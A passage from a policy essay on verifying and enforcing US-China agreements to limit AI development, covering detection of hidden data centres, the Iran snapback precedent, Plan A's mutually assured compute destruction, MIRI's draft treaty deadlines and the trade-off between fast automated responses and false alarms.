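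Most of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also need years of development. Inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. This would work sooner but requires the openness that states have often refused.

By mid-2026 some of the hardware was in trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system, which runs on a single rack of Nvidia chips and checks declared work by rerunning parts of it. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat such mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds this equipment and has an interest in its success, but adversarial testing is the right kind of evidence. *US-China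 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

Hidden sites are a harder problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site that size draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and with 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. One computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that.

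A state that deliberately hides its chips could be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Public sources have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may know more. The 10,000-chip limit for satellites comes from a single public analysis. The paper does not cover what should follow detection.

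Both papers treat tracking chips from the factory as more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips to a declared site. Chips that a state had hidden before signing would remain a problem.

Research itself is even easier to hide. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers made around half of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips. A secret laboratory could therefore find improvements but would struggle to tell which ones work at full scale. It could still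 shorten its country's breakout time before anyone started a forbidden training run, leaving a rival less time to respond than it thought it had.

### What neither delay can repair

If a response takes as long as the breakout time, no monitoring can give enough warning to stop the rival. Being ready to respond doesn't help, though, if the violation is never detected.

Between these extremes, the effect of undetectable cheating is easy to add to Gan's model, which lets inspectors find any project if they have long enough. Suppose a secret project has a probability u of being impossible to find. The chance of catching it in time is then

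(1 − u)(1 − e^(−mw)),

and with the baseline payoffs this still has to reach 0.32. If u is above 0.68, even unlimited monitoring cannot deter a breakout. With the most monitoring the countries will pay for, an instant restart and the full 12-month window, u cannot be higher than about 0.35. So an agreement can survive some undetectable cheating, but it fails if a cheater has much more than one chance in three of staying hidden indefinitely.

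If a government acts on only a fraction of its findings, that fraction replaces 1 − u, the chance that a violation is ever found. A rival that expects its opponent to act on two findings out of three is as hard to deter as one with a one-in-three chance of never being found. With the baseline payoffs, even perfect sensors would fail to deter a breakout if leaders acted on less than about a third of their findings.

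Gan's model gives response time extra weight partly because it treats detection as random and response as fixed. In the model, a search that takes 31 months on average may succeed in the second month, whereas a restart always takes five months. Real governments' response times vary, and in the older cases they ranged from three days to six years. A would-be cheater that cannot tell how quickly its rival will respond may hold back, even if the rival is usually slow. However, it can learn a good deal about how its rival makes decisions, such as whether the rival waits for allies or a legislature, and those delays are easier to predict than when an inspector will find a violation.

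In an exposure agreement, a large training run at a declared site should be the easiest violation to detect. Inspectors and cameras might reveal it within days, so the time left would depend almost entirely on how quickly the other side responded. Better monitoring could save only those few days, while a government that took six months to act would lose half of a 12-month breakout time. Detection time would matter more for a secret site with tens of thousands of chips, because finding it could take years or never happen. A rival would look for the way of cheating that its opponent was least able to counter, so fast responses at declared sites would push it towards hidden ones.

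## Can the response be arranged in advance?

At a declared AI site, inspectors might spot a violation within days, but governments would still have to confirm it, decide what to do and prepare. They can do part of that work years earlier, while negotiating the agreement.

| Stage | Arrangement made in advance | Example | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | An agreed definition of a violation | A fixed limit on the computation in one training run | Establishing that someone crossed it |
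| Confirmation | A deadline for the accused state to explain itself | Ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Judging the explanation |
| Decision | Authority given to one person or body | A president who can order a strike without asking Congress | That person's own hesitation |
| Decision | A default that takes effect unless someone stops it | The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran | Deciding to start the procedure |
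| Preparation and execution | A measure already in place | Kennedy's ships at sea in 1962 | Giving the order |

One of these arrangements alone is seldom enough. The ABM Treaty defined illegal radars clearly, and American officials agreed that the one at Krasnoyarsk was illegal, but five years after discovering it they still had no response ready.

### Snapback: a 30-day clock that nobody started for six years

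The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran. Its negotiators also wanted a way to restore them that Russia and China could not veto, and they put one into Resolution 2231, with which the Security Council endorsed the deal:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran has significantly failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
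3. If it passes none, the old sanctions return.

Britain, France and the United States could each make sure that sanctions came back, because a veto here could only block continued relief, whereas it normally blocks new sanctions. The accuser also did not have to convince anyone. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British representative said that the procedure required only a notification of what a participant "believes constitutes significant non-performance".

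Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019. Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on August 28, 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. On September 19, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. Six old resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on September 27 (AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025). They restored an arms embargo, limits on missile development, asset freezes and travel bans (Massoud, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

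Once started, the procedure took 30 days. In 2005 and 2006, the Council had needed 455 days after the IAEA board's finding to impose its first sanctions, partly because Russia and China bargained over the wording. In 2025 the sanctions were already written. But the Europeans had waited more than six years before starting the procedure, so the 30 days made up little more than 1% of the total delay. By the time they started it, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

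The Europeans had some reason to wait. The United States had left the deal first, and China's representative blamed the whole crisis on that. The threat of snapback also gave them leverage, which they would lose by carrying it out. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they concluded Iran "did not engage seriously". The approaching expiry of their right to use snapback, in October 2025, seems to have finally forced their decision.

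The procedure also depends on other states accepting that the party starting it has the right to do so. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen Council members rejected its notification and the UN Secretariat declined to restore the sanctions, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reported that Iran argued in 2025 that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Russia also denied that they had legal grounds. The UN applied the sanctions anyway, but inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites.

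Negotiators could have made sanctions relief expire every year unless the Security Council renewed it, so that no one would have to decide to reimpose sanctions. But then any permanent member could have ended the deal by vetoing the renewal, even if Iran was complying.

### Plan A and its kill switches

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China, in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict it, and the group gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Both countries would accept inspections, publish their research and stop AI systems from rapidly improving their successors, but they would keep building chips.

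Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that such deals tend not to last. The plan guards against a collapse with mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), which covers only computing power added after the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described two versions in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In one, new American chips stop working unless China keeps supplying codes, and new Chinese chips depend on codes from the United States in the same way.

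The other version is cruder and harder to hack. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's. If a seizure began, Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips to keep them from the enemy. He suggests using both versions, and would accept other host countries if Canada or Mongolia refused.

The purpose is to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal. Suppose they are a year away from superintelligence in 2029, then pause while their stock of chips keeps growing. Kokotajlo thinks they might be only a month away if the deal collapses in 2033. They would then have only a month to control a race that would have been dangerous even over a year.

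In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi calls MACD a version of MAIM. Unlike MAIM, MACD has each country prepare its own data centres so that the other can attack them without years of hacking or bombers that can cross the Pacific. Detection should also be quick, because research sites would publish live logs that rival companies and governments could read. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly inspections, which would give a cheater a month between visits.

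The plan therefore shortens almost every stage except the decision. Even with codes, the effect of indecision depends on who sends them. If a computer in Beijing sends them automatically, American chips would keep running until somebody decided to stop the computer, whereas if an official has to approve each code, the chips would stop whenever that official hesitated.

### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material piled up outside a city while a fire waits at the gates. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times as fast. The plan's growth figures then give these results:

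| Year the deal collapses | Computing power, 2030 = 1 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | About 14 hours |

The last row is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips a project has, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. The objection is weaker against the 2033 figure, and even Kokotajlo's month would be too short for most governments to act. Israel took six months to act over Syria. Kennedy's nine days in 1962 would use up more than half of a 15-day explosion, not counting the time for detection.

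The stockpile includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies may discover new algorithms but must publish them, and regulators then ban the dangerous ones. A state that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once.

Davidson worries most about whether a state would choose to use MACD. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation restrains the attacker. Under MACD, the same fear protects the violator, because a state that punishes a violation expects to lose its own data centres. To stop the violator from rebuilding, its rival would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

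China would have a further reason not to use MACD. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps a reserve that MACD does not reach, sized to match what it had before the deal. The United States holds 80% of those reserves and China holds 8%. Using MACD would take China from having about half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. A Chinese leader who saw the United States cheat might well prefer to race than use MACD.

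Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and considers that an advantage. If destroying a rival's chips were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants them to do it only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance. But he concedes that the threat might fail in a less clear case. If an American company said it could now build superintelligence safely, and other governments half believed it, they might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres", and the United States would go ahead. He thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because it would have had several extra years to study the risks.

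Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, banning new data centres but letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, a cheater would need time to build more chips. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new kinds of AI to be riskier than more copies of existing ones, and safe methods may need a lot of computing power. If a government is slow to respond, Davidson's plan is probably better at declared sites because it shortens the breakout time less. It may be worse at hidden sites, since a small secret project gains more from a leaked algorithm than from chips it doesn't have.

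### Nothing between a complaint and destruction

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes how each country could cripple the other's economy but has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In the plan's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use, which Chinese regulators think is fine but American regulators want banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and doubts that either government would sign on those terms.

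Like MAIM, MACD lacks a trigger as clear as a missile launch. Experts who often disagree would assess the evidence of an intelligence explosion, so leaders might expect a rival to use MACD for some other reason. For instance, China might use it if the country depended less on AI chips than the United States did, or an unstable president might use it on impulse.

One of the plan's authors wrote in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose. They would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one, but thought that even without one, open research and MACD would improve on the present situation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate bans on the most dangerous research, and that anyone could check the evidence for them. In the interview, Kokotajlo said that disputes too small to justify destruction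 would go through ordinary diplomacy, with tariffs or other pressure. He said the team's "number one concern" was bad decisions by regulators.

Public evidence would help confirm a violation, but it would not settle what two governments should do when they interpret it differently. Such disagreement accounted for much of the delay over Syria's reactor. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust each other's evidence standards and whatever body settled disputes. An agreement that leaves these to be worked out during a crisis omits one of the slowest parts of the response.

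### Deadlines in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence altogether, has written out much of the missing procedure. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with numerical limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips would have to be in a monitored facility. When one state suspects another, these steps follow:

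| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| It explains itself | 5 days |
| The Executive Council decides whether to order an inspection | None |
| The accused state admits the inspectors | 24 hours after the order |
| The Council rules and chooses a remedy | None |

The steps with deadlines take at most six days altogether, but they all fall to the accused state, and the Council has no deadline. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and ordering an inspection requires consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Snapback reversed the veto to avoid this problem. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled its inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But a state must first request the inspection,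 and none did in the convention's first 25 years.

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violating state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. A state can also take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. It must say publicly what it is attacking and under what conditions it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

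Protective Actions are meant to be a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the UN, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". If a project might succeed within weeks, nearly every situation would be time-sensitive, so states could easily end up using the exception routinely. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to rely on, because a government whose data centres had just been bombed might say that the evidence was not credible. MIRI hopes its deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling, but admits that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

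Even so, the draft is much better suited to a fast response than *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which sends disputes to negotiation with no deadline and binds a state for six months after it withdraws. A leader that discovered a violation would have to wait longer to restart its research legally than the roughly five months of delay allowable at the start of a pause in Gan's example.

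### Speed against false alarms

Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would remove most of the remaining delay, but also the chance to notice a mistake.

Running many tests makes false alarms a danger even when each test is rarely wrong. Suppose the agreement covers 100 data centres, each tested daily, and a test of a compliant site gives a false alarm only once in 100,000 times. The 36,500 tests a year would then produce one false alarm about every 2.7 years. If real violations happen once in 50 years, about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

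The table compares four rules for what happens after an alarm. It assumes that the test detects a violation on the first day, that a review never dismisses a real one, and that destruction is immediate once ordered. The last two columns use Davidson's figures for 2033 and 2040.

| Rule | False destructions | In time for a 15-day explosion? | In time for a 14-hour explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy at once | One every 2.7 years | Yes | Yes |
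| One-day review that clears 90% of false alarms | One every 27 years | Yes | No |
| Three-day review that clears 99% | One every 274 years | Yes | No |
| Snapback's 30 days | Very rare | No | No |

If an intelligence explosion would take 15 days, a three-day review prevents nearly every mistaken destruction and still leaves time to stop it. If it would take 14 hours, only immediate destruction works. Compared with the three-day review, immediate destruction stops 0.02 more breakouts a year but causes 0.36 more false destructions, so it is worthwhile only if a successful breakout would be at least about 18 times as bad as destroying both countries' new chips by mistake. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would accept that ratio, but many governments would not. If the threat deterred violations, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

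Better tests would help, but to keep mistaken destructions down to one in a thousand years, the test could be wrong only once in 36.5 million tries. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one faulty software update could set off alarms at every site at once.

### Pausing a site before destroying it

Reversible measures ease the trade-off considerably. A state could withhold the codes for the suspect site while inspectors investigate, instead of destroying anything. If the alarm was false, the state resumes sending the codes and the chips start again. In the example, pausing one site for three days after each alarm would lose about one site-day a year out of 36,500, or 0.003% of the computing time. The pause would also stop a real violation during the review, so it could interrupt even an explosion that needed only 14 hours. The state could still resort to destruction if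 the review confirmed the violation or the accused state refused to let inspectors in.

This works only on chips that respond to the codes. It does nothing about a hidden site, and Davidson warns that a cheater may have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism or may copy its trained model elsewhere before the chips stop. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project concedes in its own assessment that many of the verification systems the plan needs do not exist yet. Seizing a data centre in Mongolia is no substitute for a pause, because the staff would probably destroy the chips.

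A pause that causes little disruption is also easier to abuse. A government could stop its rival's chips during a trade dispute and claim it had seen something suspicious. The agreement could limit each pause to one site and three days, after which the codes resume unless both countries or an agreed arbiter extend it. It could also cap the number of pauses. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. With the same cap, three-day pauses would take away at most 60 site-days a year, or 0.16% of the computing time in the example. That loss is small for an economy, but not for a hospital or bank that depends on the paused site and has no backup.

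A measure can also be hard to reverse in practice even when the rules allow it. When the Council voted on snapback, the American representative said that restoring the sanctions did "not preclude later removal through diplomacy". The sanctions are still in force fourteen months after they returned. A three-day pause that expires automatically would not need a second agreement to end it.
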